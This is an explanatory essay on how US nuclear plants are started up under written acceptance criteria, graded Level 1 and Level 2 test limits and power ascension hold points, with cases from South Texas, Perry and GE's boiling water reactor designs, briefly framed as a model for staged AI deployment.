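# Nuclear plant acceptance criteria and power ascension hold points, and what they could offer staged AI deployment

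## How reactor power rises and why permission comes in steps

In the United States, a new nuclear power plant reaches full output in steps. The company that holds the license first tests pumps, valves, cables and instruments with no fuel in the reactor. It then loads the fuel, starts the chain reaction at almost no power, and raises the power through a series of set levels. It waits at several of these levels until designated people have reviewed the test results and approved the next increase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, approves some of the steps itself and leaves others to the company.

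People who decide how to release AI systems face a similar problem. A developer can test a model before release, but some of its behavior appears only when many people use it or when it acts with less supervision, and by then a fault can do real harm. Reactor engineers have worked under this constraint for more than fifty years, with written acceptance criteria, fixed hold points and a public record of the cases in which these failed. It is unclear whether the practice would transfer to AI. Engineers can measure a reactor's power continuously and calculate beforehand how the core should respond, but AI developers have no agreed quantity comparable to reactor power.

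### Fission, heat and electricity

A nuclear plant is a steam plant that gets its heat from splitting uranium nuclei. Its fuel contains 3.5 to 5 percent of the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium, according to the NRC's training text *The Fission Process and Heat Production*. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, a process called fission, and releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split other nuclei, while others leak out of the core or enter materials that absorb them without splitting. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction sustains itself at a constant rate, and the reactor is critical. The term means only that the reaction is steady, and a reactor can be critical at a tiny fraction of full power as well as at full power.

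Engineers describe a chain reaction with a multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away when k is below 1, holds steady at 1, and grows above 1. To raise power, operators bring k slightly above 1 and let it settle back to 1 at the higher power level. A small share of the neutrons emerge late, from decaying fragments of earlier fissions, and this delay slows the growth enough for operators to control it.

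About two-thirds of US plants use pressurized water reactors and the rest use boiling water reactors, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017). In a pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. That water heats a separate water supply through the tubes of a steam generator, and steam from that supply drives the turbine. In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes directly to the turbine.

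Operators of both reactor types change k with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Pushing the rods into the core lowers power, and pulling them out raises it. In a pressurized water reactor, operators can also change the amount of boron, another neutron absorber, dissolved in the cooling water. The water itself also affects power because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. Hotter water is less dense and slows neutrons less well, so a rise in water temperature tends to lower power.

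The first approach to criticality shows how cautiously operators use these controls. STPEGS's *Initial Test Program*, the startup chapter in the safety report of the South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, a plant with two pressurized water reactors, describes the sequence. The crew loads fuel assemblies one at a time into water with enough boron to keep the calculated k at or below 0.95. A small neutron source sits in the core, and detectors count neutrons throughout the process. Below criticality, the neutron population the source maintains is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so it is ten times the source's contribution at k = 0.90 and twenty times at k = 0.95. The inverse of the count rate therefore falls toward zero as k approaches 1, and the crew plots it to anticipate criticality. They withdraw most of the rods, then dilute the boron with fresh water until the chain reaction sustains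 itself. If the counts stray from the expected path, they stop until they understand why and know that the cause does not endanger the plant.

A critical reactor at this stage produces no electricity and hardly any heat. In the startup sequence in the NRC's *Power Plant Engineering Course Manual*, which describes a pressurized water reactor, the coolant is already at about 550°F because the circulating pumps have warmed it before the operators pull the control rods. The operators then raise the reactor to about 3 percent power and hold it there, sending the steam past the turbine and into the condenser. After that, they spin the turbine up to 1,800 revolutions per minute and connect the generator to the grid. From then on, the reactor's power changes with the amount of steam the turbine draws. When the turbine draws more, the coolant returns to the core cooler and denser, and fission speeds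 up to match.

At 3 percent power, the reactor produces heat (thermal power) but sends no electricity to the grid (electrical power). Even at full power, only about a third of the heat becomes electricity, and the rest leaves through the condenser to a river, a lake, the sea or a cooling tower. A plant rated at 3,000 megawatts thermal therefore delivers about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The license sets a limit on heat output, called the rated thermal power, because heat tracks the rate of fission, which governs the hazard.

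### Why running at power changes the hazard

Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive. Once the reactor runs, fragments of split atoms, called fission products, build up in the fuel, and most are intensely radioactive. Three barriers keep them from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel pellets, the closed vessel and piping that hold the coolant, and the containment building around both.

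If conditions approach an operating limit, the reactor's protection system inserts the control rods within two to four seconds. This rapid shutdown is called a scram, or trip. In a pressurized water reactor the rods drop in from above, while in a boiling water reactor the drive mechanisms push them up from below. The chain reaction collapses almost at once, but the fission products keep decaying and releasing heat, which the control rods cannot stop.

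Yoshida (2011), in *Behavior of Spent LWR Fuel Decay Heat*, calculated that for uranium-235 fuel after two years of steady operation, this decay heat is about 6.5 percent of the reactor's earlier operating power just after shutdown. It falls to a tenth of that in eight hours and to a hundredth in about four months. The NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink* (1981), a guide for agency staff who review a plant's last source of cooling water, gives a formula for the day after a shutdown. The formula adds the heat from eleven groups of fission products, with half-lives from under half a second to about 29 years, and from two heavier elements that form in the fuel. For a core that has run for 16,000 hours, it gives about 0.6 percent of operating power one day after shutdown, including a 10 percent safety margin on the fission products. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives rounder and somewhat higher figures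 of roughly 7 percent at shutdown, 2 percent within the first hour and 1 percent within the first day.

At a plant rated at 3,000 megawatts thermal, decay heat of 6.5 percent is 195 megawatts, and 0.6 percent is 18 megawatts. The cladding runs at about 650°F in normal operation. The NRC puts the onset of possible cladding damage at 1,800°F and expects significant fuel damage at sustained temperatures above 2,200°F. Cooling therefore has to continue long after the scram, and NRC staff check that the water source can last at least 30 days without a refill, unless the applicant shows that it can replenish the supply. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the cooling, and decay heat melted three cores.

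The amount of decay heat depends on the reactor's power level and how long it has run. A reactor rated at 3,000 megawatts that had run steadily at 5 percent power would produce roughly 10 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown, about half of what it would still produce a full day after shutting down from full power. It would also contain far fewer fission products that an accident could release. Operators would therefore have more time to respond to a fault at 5 percent power, and the potential harm would be smaller.

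The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the current edition of Regulatory Guide 1.68, also notes that companies can correct design and construction faults more easily if they have kept power production, and with it the stock of fission products, to a minimum during testing. It adds that plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. The South Texas plan followed this rule as far as practicable. Operators would test the systems that prevent or limit accidents before passing 25 percent power, though the plan acknowledged that some of those tests would finish later.

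Some tests need a working reactor, however the schedule is arranged. Engineers cannot learn how the main steam valves close against a high flow of steam, or how the plant responds when the turbine suddenly loses its entire load, until the reactor is making that steam and carrying that load. Raising power in steps lets them learn this while the hazard is as small as the test allows. It helps much less with a fault that appears only at full power, or only after months of running, because by then the fission products have built up and the startup tests may be over.

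### Two routes to a license

The NRC has two main sets of rules for licensing a power reactor, and they place the large decisions at different times.

Under the older route, in Part 50 of the agency's regulations, a company needs two permissions. It first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the planned plant and shows how it should behave in normal operation and in accidents. Staff judge whether the preliminary design meets the agency's criteria. Years later, with the plant largely built, the company applies for an operating license, and staff check whether the final design meets the commitments the company made in the preliminary one. Both South Texas units took this route, and the company could not begin loading fuel until the agency issued the operating license. This route lets construction start before the design is complete, but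 it also leaves a major decision to the end, when the owner has already spent most of the money and opponents can still contest the license.

The newer route, in Part 52, grants permission to build and operate in one combined license, which the NRC issues before the main construction. The agency settles most design questions at that point. The license also includes a fixed list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria, known as ITAAC, to show that the finished plant is the one the NRC approved. The plant must meet every item on the list before the company loads fuel.

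Both routes require testing at power. The NRC points out that ITAAC cannot cover a test that needs fuel in the core, so an applicant under Part 52 must describe its startup tests in its safety analysis report, as an applicant under Part 50 does.

### Written criteria, hold points and three questions

An acceptance criterion is a result, written down before a test or inspection, that the plant must achieve to pass. It is useful largely because it is set in advance. Engineers who are behind schedule and have already seen a reading can usually find a reason why it is good enough, and a fixed number makes that harder.

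The fuel-loading rules at STPEGS show how specific such numbers can be, although these rules set limits for stopping work rather than criteria for passing a test. After the first eight assemblies were in place, loading had to stop immediately if a single step unexpectedly doubled the neutron count on every responding detector or raised it fivefold on any one of them. Loading also had to stop if two successive water samples showed that boron had fallen by more than 20 parts per million, and it could not resume until someone explained the drop. An alarm set at five times the current count backed up the people watching the instruments.

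A hold point is a set stage at which work or a power increase stops until named people approve the results so far. The South Texas plan set hold points at about 30, 50 and 75 percent power as a minimum. At each level, an engineering manager reviewed the completed tests, and the plant manager then approved the move to the next. Reviewers at a hold point need acceptance criteria so that they have something definite to compare the results with. Without a hold point, power may keep rising even after a test has failed its criterion.

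Together these devices serve three questions, which people involved in a dispute over a plant often run together.

Before any fuel arrives, inspectors can largely determine whether the plant was built as designed. They compare pipes, welds, cables and supports with the approved drawings, and they run equipment cold, or hot with heat from the pumps.

Checking whether a plant behaves as predicted requires operating it and comparing the results with the designers' calculations rather than their drawings. A plant can match every drawing and still vibrate or heat up in ways the designers did not foresee. Conversely, a pipe support built to the wrong earthquake load would go unnoticed through the whole startup program, because no startup test shakes the building.

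Whether a plant may take the next step depends on who has the authority to allow it, as well as on the technical results. A regulator may hold back a sound plant because the surrounding towns have no workable evacuation plan, and a manager under pressure may approve a power increase on limited test results. At South Texas, the NRC decided whether the company could load fuel and operate at all. The company's own plant manager then decided whether to raise power from 30 percent to 50, and from 50 to 75.

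## Startup test programs and power hold points, from 1973

The hold points at South Texas followed advice in Regulatory Guide 1.68, which the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, first issued in November 1973. The NRC has revised the guide four times, in 1977, 1978, 2007 and 2013. The agency's online list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, still showed the 2013 edition as the latest at the end of February 2026. NRC staff decided in 2023 to revise it again, mainly to merge it with two companion guides and update its references to international standards. They knew of no problem with its technical content.

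The guide is not binding. NRC regulations require a company to plan its startup tests and to test safety equipment under written procedures with acceptance limits from the design documents. The guide describes one way to meet these requirements that NRC staff will accept, and a company may propose another. Staff may not call a departure from the guide a violation unless the guide is part of that plant's licensing basis. But the company's own test plan goes into its safety analysis report. Inspectors check the startup against the commitments there, so a company that has committed to stopping at 50 percent power cannot skip that stop merely because the guide is optional.

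### Testing before the reactor makes power

Construction tests come first. Crews flush pipes, check wiring, calibrate instruments and fill pipes and vessels with water under pressure to find leaks. Once these tests show that a system's parts are in place and working, the builders hand the system over to the startup team.

Preoperational tests then check whole systems, still without fuel in the reactor, and each test has its own acceptance criteria. At STPEGS, for example, a battery charger for ordinary plant equipment had to fully recharge its battery within 12 hours while still supplying its normal loads. The NRC advises companies to run equipment long enough to reach its normal temperatures and pressures, because defects in design, manufacture or installation often cause failures early in use.

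In the hot functional test, operators bring the reactor's cooling system to operating temperature and pressure, using heat from the main coolant pumps. The South Texas plan called for running those pumps at full flow for at least 240 hours, enough to put more than a million vibration cycles on the metal structures inside the reactor vessel. Workers would then lift the structures out and inspect them for damage. This inspection is much harder once a reactor has run at power, because the structures are then highly radioactive.

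Companies do not always finish these tests before they load fuel. At Beaver Valley Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, the Duquesne Light Company deferred some preoperational tests until after fuel loading, provided that earlier testing gave reasonable assurance they would succeed. The South Texas plan required a technical justification for any unfinished test and a stated power level for completing it.

During fuel loading, a senior licensed operator with no other duties supervises the crew. Once the core is full, the crew times how long the control rods take to enter it in a scram. If a rod's time differs from the average by more than two standard deviations, the NRC advises retesting the rod, perhaps three times.

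Engineers then predict the boron concentration and rod positions at which the reactor should first become critical. Operators approach that point slowly enough that the neutron population never grows more than about 2.7-fold in 30 seconds. They also set the automatic trip for high neutron levels to its lowest value, between about 5 and 20 percent of full power, so that the reactor shuts down early if the prediction is badly wrong.

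Low-power tests normally stay below 5 percent power. The crew measures how strongly the control rods suppress the reaction and how temperature and boron affect it. Each measurement has its own tolerance. Engineers use the results to calculate whether the rods could still shut the reactor down if the most effective rod stuck outside the core. A map of the neutrons across the core can also show that a fuel assembly is in the wrong position. The crew leaves some tests until this phase because they need more heat than the pumps can supply.

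### Raising power

The company reviews and approves the low-power results before it starts the power ascension. In section C.8 of the guide, the NRC recommends hold points at least at about 25, 50 and 75 percent power for pressurized water reactors. A company can add its own test plateaus. South Texas, for example, planned one at 90 percent for Unit 1, the first of its two reactors.

For boiling water reactors, the NRC recommends hold points at suitable combinations of power and water flow. Operators can raise power by pumping water through the core faster, which sweeps out steam bubbles and leaves more liquid water to slow the neutrons. The same power can therefore occur at several flow rates, and the core may behave differently at each. GE-Hitachi's *Design Control Document* (2010) for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor defines the test plateaus on a map of power against flow.

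The guide gives approximate power levels for many of the tests, including these:

| Reactor power | Test |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | Loss of the turbine generator together with all outside electricity |
| Before exceeding 25% | Removal of decay heat, including by the auxiliary feedwater pumps |
| 50% | One control rod fully inserted, then returned to its group |
| 75–85% | Control of slow power swings caused by xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons (pressurized water reactors) |
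| 100% | Turbine trip, and sudden loss of the full electrical load |
| 25, 50, 75 and 100% | Heat distribution in the core, calibration of important instruments, and response to changes in electrical load |

This order reflects the NRC's two main reasons for a gradual ascension: safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment, and faults are easier to correct before many fission products have built up. Auxiliary feedwater pumps supply the steam generators when the main pumps fail, and after a scram from high power the plant may rely on them to remove decay heat. The crew therefore tests them before the plant passes 25 percent power. The crew cuts off the outside electricity at 10 to 20 percent power, when there is little decay heat to remove if the backup supply fails.

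Workers may be able to reach a faulty valve to repair it after a few days at 25 percent power, but after a year at full power the valve may be in a high-radiation area. The turbine trip and loss of full load tests must still be done at 100 percent power, but by then the crew should have tried the protective equipment at lower power levels.

Earlier companies typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational testing and three for startup testing, and the NRC expects a company to justify a much shorter schedule. The South Texas schedule began preoperational tests 18 months before fuel loading and allowed 10 days for loading, 30 days for low-power tests and 16 weeks for power ascension.

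The NRC also treats an overlong power ascension as a warning that the company may be unable to operate and maintain the plant well, or that the design may have a basic problem. But delays can have more ordinary causes. At Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, a transformer fire in the switchyard halted testing on August 30, 2016. Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing* reported that the unit's own systems responded as designed, but the owner had to replace the transformer before testing could resume. The unit completed its last test, a sudden loss of half its electrical load from full power, on September 30. A long delay should therefore prompt a search for the cause, but it doesn't prove that the reactor has a fault.

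### The first plateau at South Texas

South Texas started up in the late 1980s and ran its first test plateau at 30 percent of rated power. The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980), also known as Inspection Procedure 72600, contains instructions for inspectors at this stage of a pressurized water reactor's startup. It lists six tests whose results inspectors should examine in detail, and all six were on the test list for South Texas Unit 1. Plants can run some of these tests below the plateau, and inspectors review the results at the plateau.

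The crew first holds the reactor steady. In a related procedure, the NRC (1980) told inspectors to confirm that temperatures, control rod positions and boron concentration had time to settle, because a change in any of them affects the reaction. Engineers then calculate the reactor's heat output from the flow and temperature of the water it heats, and adjust the neutron detectors to match. Without this calibration, operators could believe the reactor was at 30 percent power when it was several percentage points higher.

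Two of the six tests measure the core in steady or slowly changing conditions. The crew finds the power coefficient by changing power slightly and measuring how strongly the warmer fuel and water damp the reaction. In the core performance test, they map the heat output through the core and look for the hottest spots.

The pseudo rod ejection test imitates an accident in which coolant pressure throws a control rod out of the core. Operators slowly withdraw one rod and measure how the distribution of power in the core changes. South Texas planned this test for Unit 1 only. For some tests, the NRC allows a later plant to rely on results from an earlier one of essentially the same design, so the first unit can have more tests than later ones.

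The other three tests involve the whole plant. In the natural circulation test, operators stop the main coolant pumps and check that the water keeps circulating as hot water rises and cooler water sinks. In another, they cut off the outside electricity and check that the plant's own supplies take over. In the third, the smallest crew allowed on a shift shuts the reactor down from panels outside the control room, as operators would have to do if fire or smoke forced them out.

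For a second group of tests, the inspectors confirmed only that the company had evaluated the results. These tests covered automatic controls, a dropped control rod, vibration and the plant computer.

Before the company raised power, the NRC expected it to have finished all the tests and resolved every unexpected result. If the company wanted to drop a required test, inspectors checked that it had written authorization from the NRC's reactor licensing office. The company also had to put the operating limits for the next power level into effect and survey the plant for leaks and uneven core power. Finally, it had to extrapolate the results so far, compare them with the predicted performance, and conclude that it was "reasonable and prudent" to continue to at least the next plateau.

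The current guide describes this extrapolation in more detail. Just before raising power, the crew resets the automatic trip to no more than 20 percent above the next level. Engineers then project two measurements to that trip point: the highest heat output per foot of fuel rod, and the margin to the point at which a film of steam would cover a rod and keep the water from cooling it properly.

Suppose the hottest stretch of fuel rod produces 4 kilowatts per foot at 30 percent power, and the reactor is set to trip at 60 percent during the 50 percent plateau. If the rod's output rises in proportion to reactor power, it would reach 8 kilowatts per foot at the trip. Engineers can compare that figure with the prediction and the fuel's limit while the reactor is still at 30 percent. If it is too high, they can hold power there and look for the reason.

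This calculation assumes that the pattern of heat in the core stays roughly the same, which is one reason to map it again at 50 percent. It also cannot predict effects that start abruptly. Steam lines can begin to resonate when the flow reaches a certain speed, as a bottle does when someone blows across its neck. The NRC therefore recommends separate vibration monitoring at each step and tells companies to reduce power if the data suggest that pipes or components could reach their structural limits.

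### Who releases a hold

The company normally releases its own holds. At South Texas, the plant manager had to approve raising power past a hold, but shift managers, who ranked below him, could refuse or stop a test if conditions endangered people or equipment or would break an operating limit.

Other plants gave more of the review to a committee. At Beaver Valley, a Joint Test Group approved the test procedures and recommended whether to accept the results. Its members came from Duquesne Light, Westinghouse (the reactor supplier), and the engineering firm Stone and Webster. GE-Hitachi described a similar group for its boiling water reactor. That group and plant management together approve results at hold points.

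Including the supplier in the review group helps because its engineers know best what the design calculations predicted. But the supplier and the owner both have a commercial interest in a finished plant, and the group may contain nobody who gains from a delay.

As an outside check, NRC inspectors receive the startup test procedures at least 60 days before the scheduled fuel loading, watch some of the tests and independently examine a selection of the results. Their reading of a procedure does not count as approval, and the guide does not require an inspector's signature at the 25, 50 or 75 percent hold. The NRC's *AP1000 Startup Test Inspections*, written for the reactor design built at Vogtle in Georgia, describes the same arrangement, in which inspectors witness tests and determine whether the company is evaluating the results against the acceptance criteria. The NRC can order a plant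 to shut down, but an ordinary hold can end without NRC action.

A missed criterion does not necessarily end the test program either. At South Texas, engineers had to write a nonconformance report if a system could not meet its criteria. Under the guide, the company lists faults and repairs in its final startup report and justifies accepting any equipment that fell short of a prediction or requirement. Reviewers at a hold therefore have to decide which failures are serious enough to keep power down. Engineers at boiling water reactors make part of that decision before the tests begin, by sorting their criteria into two grades.

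## Level 1 and Level 2 criteria in boiling water reactor startups

The two grades are called Level 1 and Level 2. A missed Level 1 criterion stops the program from moving on, while a missed Level 2 criterion starts an investigation, usually without stopping testing. The Perry Nuclear Power Plant's *Initial Test Program* (2003) explains both grades. It is the startup chapter of the safety analysis report for the plant, which is in Ohio and has a General Electric (GE) reactor.

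When a test does not meet a Level 1 criterion, operators put the plant in a condition that earlier testing has shown to be safe, and hold it there. Tests compatible with this condition can continue. Meanwhile, engineers adjust the equipment, with help from outside specialists if needed, and then repeat the part of the test that failed. Their report on the successful test must describe how they solved the problem.

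Level 2 criteria mostly concern how smoothly a system responds to a disturbance, which engineers can often improve by changing its settings. When a system misses a criterion, they check its settings, as well as the measurements and analysis, which may be wrong. If they change the equipment, they repeat the test. If a control system still misses its criterion after "a reasonable effort", they may leave it as it is and explain their recommendation in writing.

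Perry also had Level 3 criteria for single components and the inner parts of control systems. Engineers could accept a slightly slow component if an adjustment elsewhere made up for it. They did not have to repeat a test that met all its Level 1 and Level 2 criteria, even if it missed a Level 3 criterion. They set no Level 3 criteria for the systems that protect the fuel and the reactor vessel.

For each power plateau, Perry's staff wrote an instruction that listed the scheduled tests, and they used it to check that they had dealt with every open item, including missed Level 2 criteria, before going further. But if they eventually met all the Level 2 criteria in a test, they did not have to record the earlier failure unless others could learn from it. This saved paperwork but hid how often equipment had needed a second attempt.

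### How fast an oscillation dies away

The pressure regulator test shows how Level 1 and Level 2 criteria set different limits on the same kind of behavior. A boiling water reactor needs close control of steam pressure because a rise in pressure shrinks the steam bubbles in the core, which raises power. The regulator keeps pressure steady by adjusting the valves that send steam to the turbine or around it to the condenser.

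In the test, operators quickly lower the regulator's target pressure by about 10 pounds per square inch (psi), then raise it again. Pressure may oscillate around the new target. Engineers describe this oscillation with the decay ratio, the height of one peak divided by the height of the previous peak on the same side of the target. If the first peak is A and the decay ratio r stays constant, the peak n cycles later is A × rⁿ.

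Perry's Level 1 criterion was that no pressure-related variable should respond with growing swings. The Level 2 criterion was a decay ratio of 0.25 or less. The following table applies both to an invented first overshoot of 4 psi:

| Decay ratio | Successive peaks (psi) | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4, 1, 0.25, 0.06 | Met | Met |
| 0.9 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 | Met | Missed |
| 1.1 | 4, 4.4, 4.8, 5.3 | Missed | Missed |

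At a ratio of 1.1, the control system is amplifying the disturbance, and operators cannot safely assume it will stop. At 0.9, the plant is stable but settles slowly, and engineers can look for better settings while other tests continue.

Read literally, the Level 1 criterion would also allow an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Another Level 2 criterion covered that case by requiring that any steady oscillation caused by the pressure controls change steam flow by no more than 0.5 percent of rated flow.

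The same limit of 0.25 applied elsewhere in the plant, but not always at the same grade. It was only a Level 3 criterion for the water system that drives the control rods. The grade therefore depended on what the oscillation could affect as well as on its size.

### Valves and turbine trips

Perry's main steam isolation valves close the pipes that carry steam out of the containment. They have to shut quickly if a steam pipe breaks, to limit the loss of coolant. But if they all shut too quickly while the reactor is at power, the trapped steam raises the pressure, which raises the power.

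The Level 1 criterion therefore set both a minimum and a maximum closing time for each valve, 2.5 and 5 seconds. The closing times of the fastest valve in each steam line also had to average at least 3.0 seconds. If the fastest valves in four lines took 2.6, 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 seconds, each would pass on its own, but their average of 2.8 seconds would fail.

Engineers also decided beforehand how to time the valve. They measured the time from the closing signal until the valve was 90 percent closed, then calculated the time for the last 10 percent from its average speed between 10 and 90 percent. A valve that reached those two points at 0.7 and 3.9 seconds would have moved at 25 percent of its travel per second. The last 10 percent would add 0.4 seconds, for a total of 4.3 seconds.

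The Level 2 criteria for these valves were meant to let the owner test them one at a time during normal operation without shutting down the reactor. When one valve closed, the pressure had to stay at least 10 psi below the scram setting, and the neutron level at least 7.5 percent below its own trip setting. If the plant missed these margins, the owner could run the routine test at lower power. An unnecessary scram interrupts electricity production, but the protection system is still working as intended.

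In Perry's turbine trip test, the turbine's stop valves shut within a tenth of a second and pressure in the reactor rises. Engineers set two limits on the rise during the first 30 seconds. The Level 2 limit was the predicted rise, and the Level 1 limit was 25 psi higher. If engineers had predicted a rise of 100 psi, a rise of 110 psi would require an investigation and a rise of 130 psi would stop the program.

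Another Level 1 criterion for trips above 50 percent power covered the bypass valves, which send steam to the condenser when the turbine cannot take it. They had to begin opening within 0.1 second of the turbine valves starting to close and reach at least 80 percent of their capacity within 0.3 second.

### Why a single grade works badly

A startup program has many criteria, and a new plant will probably miss some for harmless reasons. Suppose there are 200, each with an independent 2 percent chance of a harmless miss. The plant would have about a 2 percent chance of meeting all 200, and the company should expect about four misses. If every miss stopped the program, managers would soon press for looser limits. Limits loose enough to avoid these stops might also let a serious fault through. With two grades of criteria, engineers can keep a tight limit as a warning and stop the program only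 for results that threaten an important assumption.

Even a Level 1 limit can cause false alarms if engineers set it carelessly. At Perry, pipes had to be free to expand as they heated up, and movement outside the Level 1 tolerance put the test on hold. But friction makes pipes move in jerks, and early in the heating the vessel often pushes them in the opposite direction from the final prediction. Engineers therefore applied the criterion only once temperatures were high enough for a meaningful comparison with the prediction. They also paired some of the instruments and discounted an excessive reading if only one of the pair showed it, because a real obstruction should disturb the pipe in several places. This rule might sometimes lead them to discount a correct reading.

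A hold can also let operators raise power within a limit. Perry had a steam-driven pump to supply the reactor with water when the main steam lines were shut. Level 1 required the pump to reach its rated flow within 30 seconds of starting. If it did not, operators could raise power only to a preset limit until engineers fixed the problem. A reactor running at lower power produces less decay heat, so a weaker pump may be enough for a time. Owners later graded stress limits for steam dryers in a similar way when they raised the licensed power of older plants.

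The grades did not completely separate safety from commercial performance. Perry's Level 1 criteria included the steam output the supplier had promised in its contract. Yet the test of shutting down and controlling the reactor from outside the control room had only a Level 2 criterion. Managers could still have ordered a hold if that test failed, but the grade did not require one.

Engineers could also grade similar limits differently at different reactors. At Perry, a limit of 0.1 percent on moisture in the steam was a Level 2 criterion. In its 2010 design control document for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy made 0.1 percent a Level 1 limit for a test of the steam-drying equipment. The Level 2 criterion for that test required the crew to stop reducing power once moisture passed 0.01 percent. Because a Level 2 criterion could require a stop, a reviewer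 needs to check the consequence written for each test as well as the criterion's level.

### A Level 1 limit that moved at Perry

Perry's engineers found during startup that one of their Level 1 limits did not match the plant. The limit concerned the feedwater pumps, which return water from the condenser to the reactor. If the pumps' controls fail and they run at maximum speed, the extra cold water raises the reactor's power, so the safety analysis has to assume some maximum flow. The Level 1 limit was 130 percent of rated flow at a reactor pressure of 1,080 psi. A Level 2 criterion also required the pumps to be able to deliver at least 115 percent.

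Engineers calculated from the startup tests that the pumps could deliver 143 percent. The company used that figure in its later safety analyses for new fuel loads and made it the limit for any future test of this kind, according to a note in Perry's safety analysis report. It is unclear from the note whether the company declared a formal Level 1 failure or held power while it dealt with the result.

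Changing the limit after seeing the result can be justified here, even though written criteria seem meant to prevent exactly that, because the 130 percent figure protected an assumption in a calculation. If engineers repeat the calculation with the true flow and the fuel still stays within its limits, the plant is as safe as the original criterion was meant to make it. The justification depends on the new analysis. Only replacing 130 with 143 in the test procedure would have removed the warning without addressing the hazard.

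### What the NRC asked GE in 1991

The levels are useful only if the people running the tests can tell them apart and know what each one requires. NRC staff doubted that testers could do this when they reviewed GE's test plan for the ABWR, a standard design that GE was offering for companies to build later. The staff's comments and GE's replies appear in a GE manager's letter in *GE Responses to GE/NRC May 7, 1991 Meeting* (Mitchell, 1991).

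The staff objected that several tests had imprecise criteria, such as "function properly", "specified tolerances" and "perform as specified". Two engineers could watch the same pump and disagree about whether it had functioned properly. The staff asked GE to tie each criterion to something definite, such as an operating limit, an engineering code or an assumption in the safety analysis. They also pointed out that most of GE's test descriptions used "should", which did not commit anyone to doing anything.

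GE agreed to reconsider the word "should". It replied "To be determined" on the imprecise criteria, and added that it had expected to supply precise ones through the ITAAC, the checks a plant must pass before fuel loading. That could work for pumps and valves tested without fuel, but not for setting a limit for a turbine trip at full power, because that test needs fuel in the core.

GE planned to hold the plant after it failed some criteria and only analyze the data after it failed others. The staff also could not tell which criteria belonged in which group, so they asked GE to sort them test by test. GE answered that the future owner would describe the specific actions in its startup manual. It gave much the same answer when the staff asked whose approval the plant would need before each power increase.

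Mitchell listed the comments on criteria among several items that GE would answer more fully by the end of June, so its response on the grades was not final. GE had a fair point about approvals, because it could not name a manager in a company that had not yet ordered a reactor. The argument is weaker for the grades, because whether a pressure rise threatens the vessel depends on the design, which GE knew better than any future owner would.

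By the 2010 edition, GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy had largely met the request to sort the criteria, defining Level 1 and Level 2 and assigning criteria to them under the individual startup tests. Level 1 normally covers values that engineers assumed in the design or the safety analysis, while Level 2 covers expected performance. Once engineers have solved the problem behind a Level 1 failure, they "may" repeat the test, which is slightly looser than the rule at Perry, where they had to repeat it.

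Some of the criteria are still imprecise. Equipment that treats radioactive gas and liquid must "function properly", which is explained as having no gross malfunction. These are Level 2 criteria, and separate Level 1 criteria limit how much radioactive material the plant may release. Those limits make the vagueness less dangerous, but an engineer still has to decide how bad a malfunction must be to count as gross. For many other tests, the numbers are in the operating limits or in more detailed test specifications.

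The owner still decides who can approve a power increase. It must name the required permissions in its startup manual and submit the manual for NRC review when it applies for a combined license. Owners of earlier plants settled such questions in their own safety reports. At Grand Gulf Nuclear Generating Station in Mississippi, for example, one Startup Supervisor had the authority to accept or reject every test result, according to the plant's *Updated Final Safety Analysis Report* (2016). GE's engineers advised the supervisor by reviewing tests and helping interpret the data, but they could not overrule him.

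## Comparing measured with predicted reactor behavior

Many startup criteria, such as Perry's limits on the pressure rise after a turbine trip, come from calculations. Calculated values matter even more in the startup physics tests, in which the crew measures the core at low power and maps it as power rises.

These tests check the model of the core as well as the reactor itself. Engineers can't safely break a steam pipe at full power to see whether the fuel survives, so they rely on calculations that depend on the same model used to predict the test results. If the model's predictions are wrong at almost no power, engineers have less reason to trust it for accidents. The NRC lists validating the analytical models among the main objectives of a startup program, separately from showing that the builders installed the equipment as designed.

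A reactor can therefore behave safely and still fail a physics test. A group of control rods might be 20 percent stronger than predicted, which makes the reactor easier to shut down. But rods absorb more when more neutrons reach them, so the fuel around them may run hotter than the model predicts. Engineers need to know which part of the calculation was wrong before anyone raises power.

### Predicting the critical point

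Operators first compare measured with predicted behavior as they approach criticality. The neutron level is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so it doubles between k = 0.90 and 0.95, again by 0.975, and again by 0.9875. No particular count rate marks the critical point, so operators plot the inverse of the count rate, which falls to zero there.

Operators rarely know the strength of the source, so they divide the starting count by the current one. The first three columns below come from a worked example in *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest readings reaches zero.

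| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count ÷ current count | Projected critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13 |

By the time the rods are 4 inches out, operators can tell that the reactor will go critical at about 13 inches. Rods have little effect at the start of their travel because few neutrons reach the edge of the core, so the first projection is 9 inches too far. Operators who trusted the first projection and pulled the rods straight to 20 inches would go well past criticality.

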